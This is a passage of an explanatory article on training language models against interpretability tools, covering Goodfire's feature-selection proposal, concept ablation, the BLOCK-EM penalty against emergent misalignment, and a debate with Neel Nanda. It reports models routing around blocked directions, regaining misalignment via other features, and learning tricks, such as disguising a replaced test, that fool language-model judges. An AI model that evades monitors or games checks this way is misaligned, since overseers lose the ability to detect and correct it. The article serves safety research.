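A feature with an activation of 2 and a product dᵢ · g of −0.4 gets a share of −0.8. The negative sign means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training will tend to strengthen it. Each feature has a description in words. In the pirate example, the features include maths and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A developer could then choose to have the model learn only the maths. Goodfire suggests that a language model given written principles could eventually make this choice for every training example.

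Goodfire says that deleting the pirate direction from every gradient, the obvious way to carry out the choice, eventually fails. Suppose the logit for a pirate word is p + 0.1q, where p is the strength of the pirate feature and q that of another direction that slightly favours the word. Both start at 0, and a logit of 2 fits the training text best. Ordinary training ends with p at about 1.98 and q at about 0.2. Deleting the part of the gradient that changes p keeps p at 0 and makes training about 100 times slower, but q rises to 20 and the logit still reaches 2. The model has then learned to talk like a pirate without any change in the pirate feature.

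Goodfire calls the alternative "not fighting backprop". It says some algorithms can select what a model learns without causing it to find another route, but its essay does not describe one, so outsiders cannot yet judge the central step. The essay names several published methods as inspirations, including gradient routing.

The approach also depends on accurate descriptions of the features. *The Story So Far*, an account of interpretability research, says that a feature researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to unrelated text. A reply in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum discussion, argues that choosing among features is safe only if developers understand all of them, because otherwise the selection pressure moves into the parts they don't understand. SAEs do leave part of a model's activations unexplained,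 but this objection is most serious when the training data strongly favour the unwanted lesson. If another lesson fits the data equally well, training puts less pressure on the model to learn the unwanted one in a hidden way.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, another of Goodfire's inspirations, relies on this kind of alternative. During training, the program removes a chosen concept from the model's activations. If u is the concept's direction, with length 1, it replaces each activation vector h with

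h − (u·h)u.

For example, if h is (3, 2) and the concept is the second coordinate, the later layers receive (3, 0). Suppose the training data fit both an intended rule and an unintended one that depends on the concept. The unintended rule cannot lower the loss while the concept is missing, so the model has to learn the intended one. Neel Nanda, who helped develop the method, says it works to some extent. In his view, getting around the block only has to be harder than learning the intended rule, not impossible.

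Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves a bias in its activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested whether removing the bias direction during training would prevent this. The bias became modestly smaller, but much of it remained in every model.

A penalty on chosen features worked much better in *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026). The paper studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas. Its main model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned to give bad financial advice and then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

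To find the responsible SAE features, they compared the original and misaligned models and selected features whose average activation had changed most. They then tested each candidate by adding its direction to the original model's activations and subtracting it from the misaligned model's. They kept features that could both cause and reduce misalignment. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

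max(z − z₀, 0)²,

where z is the feature's activation in the model in training and z₀ its activation in a frozen copy of the original. If z₀ is 0.5 and z rises to 0.8, the penalty is 0.09. If z falls to 0.3, the penalty is zero. For features that fall with misalignment, the formula is reversed.

Across six kinds of bad advice, a strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average. The models gave the requested bad advice about 4% less reliably, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Unlike RLFR, this method sends gradients through the reading of the model's internals. It could work anyway because the model only had to learn to give bad advice in one area, and it could do that without changing its answers elsewhere.

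When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the training for much longer, misalignment returned, and their tests suggested that the model had begun to use other features or layers. Extending the penalty restored only part of the protection. In the example with p and q, blocking a direction likewise slows the unwanted learning at first but does not stop it.

### Tools held back for testing

If training can eventually get around one tool, developers might still detect the problem with another. Goodfire proposes using some interpretability tools in training and reserving others for testing. The training tools must use little compute because they run at every step. Before release, a company could examine a model for much longer, for example with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, or with extended investigations by AI agents.

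Goodfire acknowledges that the proposal is untested and that many tools share an assumption. SAEs and related methods, for example, assume that activations are sums of a few features from a large set. If training moves information into a form that violates this assumption, all of these tools may miss it. Goodfire is therefore more hopeful about tools that can learn complicated relationships.

Evidence from monitors that read text supports this concern. Wong and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for hacks that a language-model judge detected, and by the end of training the judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in the training fell by 30% to 34%. The trained model had learned tricks that worked on all four judges, such as adding explanations that made a replaced test look innocent. Different tools for reading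 activations might have more varied weaknesses than four language models with the same prompt, but this would need to be tested.

The post that compared the process to natural selection proposes a different safeguard. A company could train on interpretability tools if it ran its safety evaluations on the last version from before that training and published that version too. Users could then choose the older model, for which the evaluations would remain valid. This does not help anyone evaluate the new model, which is presumably the one the company wants people to use.

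### Nanda's case for the research

Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that researchers should study training on model internals instead of treating it as forbidden. Developers need to train models to behave well where good behaviour is hard to define from the outside, and a model's internals might show whether it did something for the right reasons or only because it recognised a test. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Developers accept this when they train on behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to rule out training on internals before anyone knows how much damage it does.

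He considers some versions safer than others. Methods that steer a model towards one of several ways to fit the data seem more promising to him than methods that have to resist a strong training signal. He also worries more about probes that developers retrain repeatedly than about a fixed probe, because repeated retraining pushes the model to become hard for any probe to read. After training against a fixed probe, developers can probably still fit a new one. The experiments with refitted probes described earlier did not show this damage, but their training was brief.

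One critic replied that training on activations could leave developers without an independent check. If they train only on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought, and if they also train on that, they can check the activations. If they train on the activations too, a model that appears honest may be dishonest in ways they can no longer detect. Nanda answered that there are several ways to read the internals, so if simple probes fail, more complex probes or activation oracles may still work. He also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as the final check, and says he does not trust any existing lie detector.

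Other critics do not object to the research but fear that Goodfire will sell the method to the companies that build the most capable models. Nanda thinks these companies are unlikely to adopt it soon, because their training systems would be hard to change. One critic estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take at most a few days, and Nanda conceded that this version would be easier than he had suggested.

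They also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. One critic expects companies to use any method that seems to stop reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem, and thinks this is backwards. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test whether a method hides the problem. He thinks showing that a model has learned to evade a tool would not be enough, because critics would also have to show that the tool was useful.
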